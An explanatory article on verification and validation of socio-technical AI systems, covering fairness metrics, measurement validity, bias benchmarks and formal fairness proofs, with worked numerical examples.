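# Verification and Validation of Socio-Technical AI Systems: What Checking a System Against Its Stated Trust Properties Can and Cannot Establish

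## What do verification and validation mean for an AI system used by people?

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, a statement of what it must do that is precise enough to check. Validation means checking that the system meets the needs it exists to serve in real use. Engineers developed both for software, aircraft and medical equipment, and now apply them to AI models that score benefit claimants for risk, rank job applicants, match faces or write text. The organisations behind these systems describe them as fair, safe, transparent or accountable. A trust property is a quality like these that someone offers as a reason to rely on a system.

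Trust properties are harder to check than the correctness of ordinary software. A program that sorts numbers has one correct output for each input, so a single wrong output reveals a bug. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, contrasts this with AI systems, whose developers measure the proportion of correct decisions and accept that some will be wrong. New data can also change the answers. For a property such as fairness, there is no list of correct outputs to check against.

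### Two questions, and a muddle over the words

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?" ISO 9000, the vocabulary for the quality-management standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines both as confirmation by objective evidence. Verification confirms that the product fulfils specified requirements, and validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. For example, a ticket machine might print the correct fare every time but stand too high for anyone in a wheelchair. If its specification covers only fares, it passes verification. It still fails validation at any station where wheelchair users buy tickets.

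Not all authors follow this usage. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) reverses Boehm's pair, putting "Was the right system built?" under verification and "Was the system built right?" under validation. Levene and colleagues connect verification with a model's design and validation with its evaluation before deployment. Machine-learning developers use "validation set" for data they hold back while tuning a model, and a good score on that data does not show whether the model meets anyone's needs. So when a supplier advertises a "validated" model, a buyer has to find out what the supplier compared it with.

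### Why the check has to take in people

The word "socio-technical" comes from research on coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, published a study of British pits that had switched to the longwall method, in which machinery works one long face of coal. Under the older methods, small groups of miners who had chosen one another did the whole job of getting the coal. The longwall method split that job into separate tasks across three shifts, and each shift depended on men it hardly met. Trist and Bamforth traced low productivity and strain among the miners to the break-up of the groups. Trist and other colleagues later compared longwall teams in the Durham coalfield that had the same equipment but divided the work differently. The teams that shared tasks and pay did better, which no one could have discovered by studying only the machines.

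A socio-technical system is a technical system together with the people, rules and organisations through which it has its effects. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to machine learning and described five mistakes, or "traps". The most important for checking is the framing trap, in which developers draw the system's boundary around the model, although they want the whole procedure to be fair. For example, a court may use a model to score defendants for risk, but judges decide who goes to jail. A judge can follow the score, ignore it, or follow it for only some defendants, so a guarantee about the scores does not extend to the jailing decisions.

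Their other traps can also make a good test result misleading. Developers may move a model into a setting where it doesn't fit (portability). They may treat a formula as the full meaning of a word like "fairness", which people also settle through procedure and argument (formalism). They may overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, so that the office no longer works as it did when they studied it (the ripple effect). They may also fail to consider that the best answer could involve no technology (solutionism), a mistake that no test of the finished system can reveal.

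This advice is hard to follow, because a tester can run a model a million times on the same inputs but can't do that with a courtroom. Even so, the argument has spread since 2019. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, extends it to generative AI, the systems that produce text or images. Johnson objects to benchmarks that treat a model as an isolated predictor, and wants evaluators to trace how models, users and institutions together shape meanings and values.

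### Which properties, and whose trust?

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a widely used list of trust properties in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. According to NIST, a trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others.

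Some trust properties are much easier to measure than others. Levene and colleagues sort them into technical properties such as robustness (high performance even on unexpected or faulty input), socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, and social ones such as accountability. They concede that the borders are often unclear. Their plan for turning properties into metrics covers only the first two groups. Accountability, which concerns who answers for a system's outputs, has to be assessed using some other kind of evidence.

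A system is trustworthy if it deserves people's reliance, whether or not they trust it enough to rely on it. Patients may follow a chatbot that sounds confident but is often wrong, and nurses may ignore an alarm that is nearly always right. A company therefore can't show that its system is trustworthy with a survey of happy users.

### From a claim to a decision

Every check of a trust property goes from a claim to a construct, a specification, a measurement, a result and finally a conclusion about use. Suppose a housing association has a model that picks out tenants for free debt advice, and announces the claim that the system fairly finds tenants who need help. The construct is need, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. The specification requires the model to flag at least 80% of the tenants in each of two districts, North and South, who will fall two months behind with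 the rent in the next six months. For the measurement, staff run the model on last year's tenants and compare its flags with the rent ledger. The result is 80% in both districts, so the association concludes that the model is fit for use and switches it on.

Each step can fail. "Needs help" might mean short of money, or it might mean likely to benefit from advice, and the association may have picked the wrong one. Either way, rent arrears are a poor measure of need, since a tenant who skips meals to pay on time never falls behind. The specification also doesn't cover tenants whom the model flags for no reason. The ledger has errors, such as payments a clerk booked to the wrong account. The result may be partly luck. If 100 tenants in North fell behind and the model caught 80, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from about 71% to 87%, so its true performance could well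 be below the required 80%. Even if every earlier step holds, the conclusion may be wrong because rents have gone up since last year, or because the staff who phone the flagged tenants give up on those who speak little English.

Verification covers the middle of this chain, from specification to result, and validation covers the ends, where most of the breaks above occur.

The measurement link has a further weakness with language models, because their answers can depend on how a question is worded. In May 2022, Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google language model, near-equivalent versions of a question about family, and small changes such as replacing "unimportant" with "not important" produced divergent answers. LaMDA is now an old model, but the problem is general. A tester who asks only one version of a question can't tell a stable attitude from an effect of the phrasing.

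Real disputes are often about the specification. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, by searching a set of arrest photographs for matches with members of Congress. Of the members it wrongly matched, a disproportionate 40% were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon answered that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score above which the service reports a match, lower than Amazon recommends for high-risk tasks. Dobbe and colleagues read this as a clash between two ideas of protection. Amazon had settled the system's parameters with the customers who would use it, while the ACLU was asking what the public could count on. A rerun at Amazon's threshold would have shown how the service performs when customers follow the instructions, but not where a police department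 actually sets the threshold.

### Counting the errors

For any system that sorts people into two groups, the measurement step comes down to four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix. A true positive is a person whom the model flags and who does have the outcome in question. A false positive is a person whom it flags without cause. A false negative is a person with the outcome whom it misses, and a true negative is a person whom it rightly leaves alone. For the housing association, with 1,000 tenants in each district, the counts might look like this:

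| District | Fell behind, flagged (true positives) | Fell behind, not flagged (false negatives) | Kept up, flagged (false positives) | Kept up, not flagged (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| South | 240 | 60 | 70 | 630 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome. Here it is 10% in North (100 of 1,000) and 30% in South. That difference alone is enough to make the same model look fair on one statistic and unfair on another.

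Among tenants who kept up with the rent, the model wrongly flagged 90 of 900 in North and 70 of 700 in South. The false positive rate is 10% in both districts, so the association can truthfully report equal treatment. Among tenants whom the model flagged, 90 of 170 in North and 70 of 310 in South were flagged wrongly, so the false discovery rate is 53% in North and 23% in South. More than half of the tenants in North who get a call from the debt adviser did not need it. The false positive share, which divides wrong flags by all tenants, is 9% in North and 7% in South. All three sets of figures are correct, and people who argue about fairness often have different ones in mind, which is one reason fairness has competing definitions.

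Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is less useful than it sounds. The model is 89% accurate in North, but a model that flagged nobody there would be 90% accurate.

### How much of this do researchers do?

Verification and validation mean rather little for an AI system used by people, at least in the literature that uses the word "trustworthiness". *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to 2025, except AIES 2025, whose proceedings were not yet out. A full-text search for "trustworthiness" found 241 papers, of which the researchers screened 235 after removing six extended abstracts. They kept papers that added to the understanding of an algorithmic system's trustworthiness and treated it as part of a measure, as something their results directly addressed, or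 as a key theme of discussion. They excluded literature reviews and papers that discussed the need for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it, which left 43 papers. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers to test consistency. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.62 to 0.91 after rounds of discussion and recoding.

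Of the 43 papers, 34 (79%) gave no explicit verification or validation approach, although the review's discussion section has "nearly half" at one point. Surveys were the most common approach in the other nine, used in five papers. Two more relied on user studies with domain experts, and one combined interviews with a survey. In one of the five survey papers, 300 participants made decisions with an AI's help while the researchers tracked how their trust grew, eroded and recovered. Such a study can't show whether the AI deserved that trust, and Mehrotra and colleagues themselves criticize the field for conflating trust with trustworthiness. They add that the nine papers come from controlled settings, which makes them weak as validation, since validation is about real use.

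The count leaves out researchers who test a hiring tool for bias but never write "trustworthiness", along with plenty of other checking done under different names. The review therefore establishes only that people who write about whether AI deserves trust mostly don't report how anyone would confirm it. Mehrotra and colleagues don't expect sellers to fill this gap, because a company has little commercial reason to publicize evidence that would lower its users' confidence.

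Standards bodies are trying to supply a common method. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025) drafted a guidance document, DTS 42119-3, on verification and validation analysis of AI systems. It covers three families of technique. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a system has a stated property. Simulation places a system in an artificial environment, where developers can try out cases that would be dangerous or rare on a real road. Evaluation, the broadest family, includes benchmarks, confusion matrices, acceptance tests with users, monitoring for changes in a model after launch, and measures of calibration (whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time). The draft does not cover ordinary testing, but ISO/IEC (2025) published a separate overview of it in November 2025 as Part 2 of the same series.

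Part 3 has moved more slowly. A ballot on the draft closed in September 2025, and the text went back to committee in October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a revised version, 42119-3.2, for formal approval on 6 February 2026. ISO's catalogue lists it as under development, and the web store of ANSI, the American standards institute, lists it as a draft.

The introduction to the 2025 text says that "some AI systems can be verified", and likewise that only some can be validated. The text prescribes no single approach for all systems, so it gives an auditor no general pass mark. It acknowledges that AI systems often work in socio-technical environments full of people and other systems, but its detailed guidance on simulation is about machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. A benefits office or a personnel department would find little there to copy. ISO/IEC also define validation narrowly,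 by the needs of "end-users and organizations". In the housing example, the end-users are the staff who read the flags and the organisation is their employer, so the tenants fall outside the definition.

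## How does a word such as "fair" become something that can be measured?

Someone has to pick one meaning of the word, decide which observable events would show it, and set up a procedure for counting them. Reasonable people would make each of these choices differently, so a fairness score is only as good as the justification for them. Social scientists have long faced the same problem with intelligence, democracy and social class, and have developed ways to test whether a number measures what its users say it does. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied those tests to algorithms. They argue that many of the harms studied in research on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a concept and the number used to measure it.

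### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels, which they adapt from political science. In their example, developers want to know how much of a language model's output demeans social groups.

The background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning". The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things a reader could find in a text. The developers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of patterns, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease, and decide to count how often each pattern occurs. The instrument is the method of counting, such as trained annotators with written guidelines, plus a rule for adding up their counts. The measurements are the numbers this method produces for a sample of the output.

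Developers often skip the second level, the written definition, and go straight from a word to an instrument. The housing association with the debt-advice model did this when it used the rent ledger to measure "needs help". A written definition lets people who can't read code join the argument. Someone with a disability might point out that the list leaves out a common pattern, calling disabled people "inspirational". Without the definition, that gap would be in the annotators' guidelines, where few outsiders would look. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) gives the definition a fixed format, a "concept spec", and adds a worksheet for checking it.

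### Evidence that a measurement is valid

Many US school districts score their teachers with value-added models, which rate a teacher by changes in pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach use these scores to show how a measurement can go wrong. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score is unreliable. A reliable score can still be invalid, like a clock that is wrong by the same amount every day. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), an unreliable measure of bias may be based on a sound idea and need only better proxies, while a reliable but invalid one may turn out to be useful for measuring some other kind of bias.

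Evidence of validity comes in several kinds. Content validity is how fully a measure covers the construct. Test results, for example, leave out much of what teachers do. Convergent validity is agreement with other sound measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents, which is evidence against the score's validity. Agreement is weak evidence, though, if both measures have the same flaw. Two tools for predicting crime may agree closely because both count arrests rather than crimes.

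Discriminant validity requires that a measure not track things unrelated to the construct. One value-added system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and pupils still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect existing inequalities than that better teachers avoid those schools.

Predictive validity is a measure's ability to predict related facts that were not used to build it. For example, a sound teacher score might predict how pupils do years later with other teachers. Machine-learning developers can easily confuse predictive validity with good performance on held-out data, which is no evidence that the model was predicting the right thing.

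Finally, consequential validity covers what happens once people use the measure. Districts fired teachers over low scores, and teachers began teaching to the test. This kind of validity differs from the others because an accurate measure can still do harm, but a buyer deciding whether to adopt a scoring system will want to know about such effects. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so none of these checks has a fixed threshold for passing.

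### When the label is wrong

Much can depend on a model's label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. For example, US health systems use an algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. The programme is for patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicts each patient's medical costs over the coming year. It does not use race as an input.

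Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and health records for 2013 to 2015. They first compared costs, which were nearly the same for Black and White patients with similar scores. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. They then compared health, and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selects patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients with the same score.

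Both results hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately therefore underestimates Black patients' need relative to White patients' need. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically chosen group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

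The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. Each model predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either label. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*, retraining on patients' health data cut the bias by 84%.

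The study covers one hospital, and its count of chronic conditions understates illness in patients who rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer diagnoses on record. If Black patients have less access to care, that error probably hides part of the gap. The algorithm passed verification, since it met a specification about costs for both races, but it failed validation because it did not meet the need it was meant to serve.

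### Four meanings of "fair"

A perfect label would not settle what "fair" means. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, put the number of technical definitions at more than 21. Most arguments involve four of them, and three compare groups. For the housing association's two districts they come out like this:

| Definition | What must be equal | North | South |
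|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share flagged, among all tenants | 17% | 31% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share wrongly flagged, among tenants who kept up with the rent | 10% | 10% |
| Equal false discovery rates | Share wrongly flagged, among flagged tenants | 53% | 23% |

A tenant who pays on time will care most about the false positive rate, the chance of a needless call. The debt adviser who makes the calls will care about the false discovery rate, because a flag in North is much more likely to be wrong than a flag in South. Statistical parity doesn't depend on who fell behind. It makes sense where people think groups should get equal shares of something, or where they distrust the label. US employment regulators use a looser version, the impact ratio. Parity would be a strange goal here, because three times as many tenants need the advice in South as in North.

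The fourth definition, individual fairness, requires the same decision for people who are alike in relevant respects. A model can satisfy a group definition and still violate this one. If the false positive rate were lower in North, the association could equalise the rates by flagging a few punctual North tenants at random, but those tenants would then be called while identical neighbours were not. It is hard to say which respects are relevant. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, consider two people who differ only in sexual orientation and should see the same job advertisements. Since many gay people face discrimination in hiring and pay, their records may already differ from those of equally able colleagues, and a model that compares records will not treat them as alike.

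These definitions became famous through COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores US defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both were right about their figures, because Angwin's team had compared false positive rates and Northpointe was in effect comparing false discovery rates. Jacobs and Wallach see this as a dispute about values that the mathematics hides from the people most affected. Both sides also used the same doubtful label for reoffending. COMPAS counts a person as reoffending after a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that the police never solve.

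### Why the definitions collide

COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides, because no realistic model can equalize all of these error rates when base rates differ between groups. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved this in 2016.

Take a group of N people and a model that flags some of them. Four quantities matter:

- p is the base rate.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses.
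- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do have the outcome. It equals 1 minus the false discovery rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In this group pN people have the outcome, and the model catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. Among flagged people, right and wrong flags stand in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV. Multiplying the true positives by (1 − PPV)/PPV therefore gives the number of false positives. To get the false positive rate, divide that number by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. N cancels, which leaves:

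FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds within each group. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are the same for both groups, and only the first can differ. The first factor grows with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate.

Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups. The last two factors multiply to (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.3. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the first factor is 1 and the false positive rate is 30%. In a group with a base rate of 0.2, the first factor is 0.25 and the rate is 7.5%. With 1,000 people in each group, the model wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people without the outcome in the first group and 60 of the 800 in the second. A person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though 70% of flags are correct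 in both.

A developer can equalize the false positive rates by accepting a worse result on another measure. To lower the first group's rate to 7.5% while keeping PPV at 0.7, the model would have to miss 82.5% of the people in that group who have the outcome. The housing association's model instead has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both districts, but very different false discovery rates.

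Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores rather than yes-or-no flags. They required a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in each group. They also required the groups to have equal average scores among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores among people who don't.

Both results have two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the first factor is equal too. If prediction is perfect, there are no errors to share out. (Strictly, the equation also lets through a model that never flags anyone wrongly and misses the same share of each group, but few real models come close to that.)

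The theorem rules out one combination of statistics, so the summary people sometimes give, "fairness is impossible", overstates it. It has no bearing on individual fairness, and it doesn't show which statistic to give up. Amsterdam had to make that choice for a welfare model, and who ought to make it is a separate question. The conflict can also be small. With base rates of 30% and 33%, and the same PPV and FNR as before, the false positive rates are 12.9% and 14.8%, a gap that many people would accept. The same arithmetic applies to a caseworker who sorts files by hand, so the theorem is not an argument against algorithms in particular. It also takes the base rates as given. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even though the true ones don't.

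Developers can't assume that the public shares any of these definitions either. Datta and colleagues cite research in which people without technical training had trouble understanding the definitions, and in which those who understood statistical parity better liked it less.

### What bias benchmarks measure

Language models mostly write text rather than sort people into two groups, so these error rates often can't be calculated. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the scorer checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. BBQ contains multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, and a fair model should not change its answers when the tester swaps the groups.

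Wallach and colleagues criticize CrowS-Pairs and a similar benchmark, StereoSet, for skipping the systematized concept. Both define a stereotype broadly and relied on crowdworkers to apply the definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. If their answers differed, the score mixes several constructs in unknown proportions.

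Even a clean score would only describe how a model handles test sentences, while users care about what it writes for them. In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Kristian Lum and colleagues compared standard measures of gender bias about occupations with bias in longer texts that people might really ask for, which were bedtime stories, user personas and language exercises. The standard scores had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. Choosing the model with the best benchmark score was no better than chance at finding the model that was least biased on the realistic texts. The benchmarks therefore failed a direct test of predictive validity, though the study covers only one kind of bias.

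Most benchmark designers don't run such a test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language-model benchmarks of all kinds from six leading conferences. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 articles, and 29 experts read those that remained, leaving 445 benchmarks published up to 2024. Only 31.2% of the selected articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

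The review found that 78.2% of the articles defined what their benchmarks measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five measure something with a widely agreed definition. About 39% drew at least some items from data that was easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted arguments as well as data.

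These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers read the same article in only 46 cases, and their agreement averaged only 0.524 on a variant of kappa, which shows that validity is hard to judge reliably. Still, a difference of a few percentage points would not change the overall conclusion.

Researchers can also keep using weak benchmarks after they stop being useful. RealToxicityPrompts tests how readily a model produces toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), yet researchers were still using it widely after 2024. Its scores come from Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) object that the field now treats this classifier's scores as the truth about toxicity, despite its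 known biases.

### Faults in the checks themselves

Some auditors now test the benchmarks themselves, often by editing the items and checking whether the score changes. The score should change if an edit alters an item's meaning, but not if it alters only the wording or layout. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran such an audit on five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and recorded everything that went wrong.

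One model preferred the more stereotypical sentence in almost every CrowS-Pairs item, but its score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness because the software had marked those sentences as the correct answers. The other model scored 0.34 on BBQ, about what guessing would yield with three options, and its score did not change when the auditors swapped the social groups. That could mean that the benchmark doesn't work on this model, or that the model treats the groups alike. The auditors introduced another fault while repairing an earlier one, and found it only by looking at the raw probabilities. With two models and 200 items per benchmark, Li and colleagues can't show how common such faults are, but they do show that a finished report can hide them completely.

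One remedy is to publish the result for every test item along with the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* comes with an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, which other researchers can search for broken items. With such data, an outsider could have spotted the reversed CrowS-Pairs score by reading a few dozen answers.

More realistic tests would help with predictive validity, but they have their own weaknesses. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gathers evidence on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking flights, often for a simulated customer. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. In another study, agents' success rates shifted by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer, and the simulation was less accurate for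 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Such a test could miss the very unfairness it was built to find. Caban suggests that the losses multiply, so a test that keeps 70%, 80% and 75% of its validity at three successive stages ends up with 42%. This is a rule of thumb, because nobody has measured all three stages for any benchmark.

### Is an imperfect measure better than none?

A benchmark designer might reply that every measure is imperfect, and that a flawed but openly described one is still better than impressions. In *The Measurement Revolution*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) support part of this. They write about economics, where AI can now produce many possible measures of any one concept. They argue that researchers therefore have to state what they are trying to measure and check the result against explicit, observable criteria, but that having many possible measures does not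 make measurement subjective.

The hospital algorithm is good evidence for the reply. Cost was a poor label but a definite one, and Obermeyer and colleagues could test it because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later health. Relying on impressions would not have served Black patients much better. Doctors saw the scores and made many of the enrolment decisions themselves, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients by score alone.

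However, the reply depends on the words "openly described". Wallach and colleagues have heard a weaker version from other researchers, that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They answer that this is no longer enough now that the systems are so widely used. A score shared without its definition and data can be worse than no score, because people may stop investigating once they have it. A buyer who is told only that a model got 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs cannot tell whether that is close to the best possible result or the worst.

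## What can be proved mathematically about a model's fairness?

A proof can show that a model meets a fairness condition for every input in a stated range, or on average across a mathematically defined population. A benchmark can't do this because it covers only the items its designers included. But the condition has to be a formula, and a proof can't show that the formula matches what people mean by "fair".

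In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2025) writes the verification problem for ordinary software as E, M ⊨ P, which means that program M satisfies property P in environment E. For a lift, E might be all the ways passengers can press the buttons, M the control program, and P the requirement that the doors never open between floors. For AI, Wing replaces E with D, a model of the data the system will receive. D has to include data that nobody has seen yet, so any proof depends on assumptions about that data. M becomes a machine-learning model, which is a function over real numbers that no human can read as code.

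Wing bases the case for formal methods on their record with ordinary programs, where a proof can rule out bugs that testing would miss. Hospitals and aviation now use AI even though classifiers make mistakes, so Wing wants similar guarantees for properties such as robustness, privacy and fairness. This makes sense for properties that depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. However, Wing also lists accountability and the ethical collection of training data as requirements for trustworthy AI, and no formula about a model's outputs can establish either.

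### Individual fairness as a formula

To prove anything about individual fairness, researchers must define which people count as "alike", and many choose a strict version, in which two people are alike if they differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write the property like this:

∀x ∀s₁, s₂: f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂)

The model is f, and x is everything it receives about a person except the protected attribute. The symbols s₁ and s₂ stand for any two values of that attribute, and ∀ means "for all". The formula means that changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision.

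A tester could switch the ethnicity on the records of 10,000 past applicants and compare the decisions. If none changed, that would be good evidence, but the next applicant might still be an exception. A proof has to cover every possible applicant, including those with combinations of income, age and debt that no past applicant had.

### How a verifier works

Suppose a lender uses this small model:

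score = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.2a

Income is x₁ and debts are x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The protected attribute a is 1 for members of the ethnic majority and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves anyone who scores 1 or more. Many neural networks consist of layers of similar sums, with the same max(0, …) operation after each one.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a property. It encodes the model as equations, with one copy for a = 0 and one for a = 1, and gives both copies the same x₁ and x₂. It then looks for a case where one copy scores below 1 and the other does not.

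Next it bounds the outputs. If x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 2, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and max(0, x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 2. The score is therefore between 0 and 2 when a = 0, and between 0.2 and 2.2 when a = 1. Both ranges include approvals and refusals, so the verifier can't conclude anything yet.

It therefore splits the input space into smaller boxes and calculates new bounds for each one. Halving both ranges gives four boxes:

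| Income (x₁) | Debts (x₂) | Score if a = 0 | Score if a = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.2 | Refused either way |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1.2 | Undecided |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1.2 | Undecided |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | Undecided |

The verifier is finished with the first box and keeps splitting the others. Eventually it might reach a box where income is between 1.48 and 1.52 and debts are between 0.58 and 0.62. The score there is at most 0.94 when a = 0 and at least 1.06 when a = 1, so every applicant in the box is a counterexample. One of them, with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.6, scores 0.9 as a member of the minority and 1.1 as a member of the majority, and gets the loan only in the second case.

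Now suppose the lender uses the model only for people whose income exceeds their debts by at most 0.7. The score is then at most 0.7 when a = 0 and at most 0.9 when a = 1. Both limits are below 1, so the verifier completes the proof after computing bounds once. The proof covers infinitely many possible applicants, but it holds because the model rejects all of them.

### Why many checks end without a proof

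The bounds in this example are exact, but in larger networks they tend to be too wide. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 14, and the network's output is 1 minus a tenth of their sum. The verifier calculates a minimum of −1.8, which would require both neurons to output 14 at once. No input produces this, and the true minimum is −0.6. The verifier does not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs, and this kind of error can build up from layer to layer.

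Splitting the boxes into smaller ones tightens the bounds, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially. A verifier may therefore verify the fairness property, falsify it, or run out of time and leave it undecided. Zhang and Sun cite a 2023 study by Biswas and Rajan, who ran a verifier on 25 classifiers for three tasks. The verifier falsified the property for 19 classifiers, left 6 undecided and verified none.

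Those 19 failures don't show how much unfairness there was, because a single counterexample is enough to falsify the property. The lender's model treats the groups differently only when income exceeds debts by at least 0.8 but less than 1, which is 5.5% of the possible inputs. If that range were a million times narrower, the result would still be "falsified".

Zhang and Sun avoid the problem by starting with a network that a verifier can easily prove fair, such as one with tiny random weights. They then train it with updates that provably preserve fairness, using a technique that randomizes the sensitive attribute. The simplest fair starting point is a network whose weights are all zero. It satisfies the fairness formula but is useless because it gives everyone the same answer, so a fairness proof means little without a figure for accuracy.

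Ma and colleagues instead repair a network that is already unfair. They adjust its weights until they can prove that it treats a chosen set of people, and everyone similar to them, consistently. Across four standard datasets, the repair also removed an average of 95.93% of the unfairness on the full data, compared with 71.44% for the best earlier method. The proof covers only the chosen people and those similar to them; the 95.93% is a measurement.

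### What happens when the developer deletes the attribute

The lender could also get a proof by removing a from the model and adding a postcode:

score = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.2z

Here z is 1 for people in the east of the city and 0 for people in the west. The model no longer receives anyone's ethnicity, so changing a person's ethnicity can't change the decision. The formula holds for every input, and no verifier is needed.

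But suppose that 80% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants live in the east. Among people whose income exceeds their debts by 0.9, the model approves everyone in the east and nobody in the west. It therefore approves 80% of these majority applicants and 20% of these minority applicants, even though their finances are the same. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, reject this version of individual fairness for that reason. They add that withholding the attribute does not ensure fairness and can be harmful.

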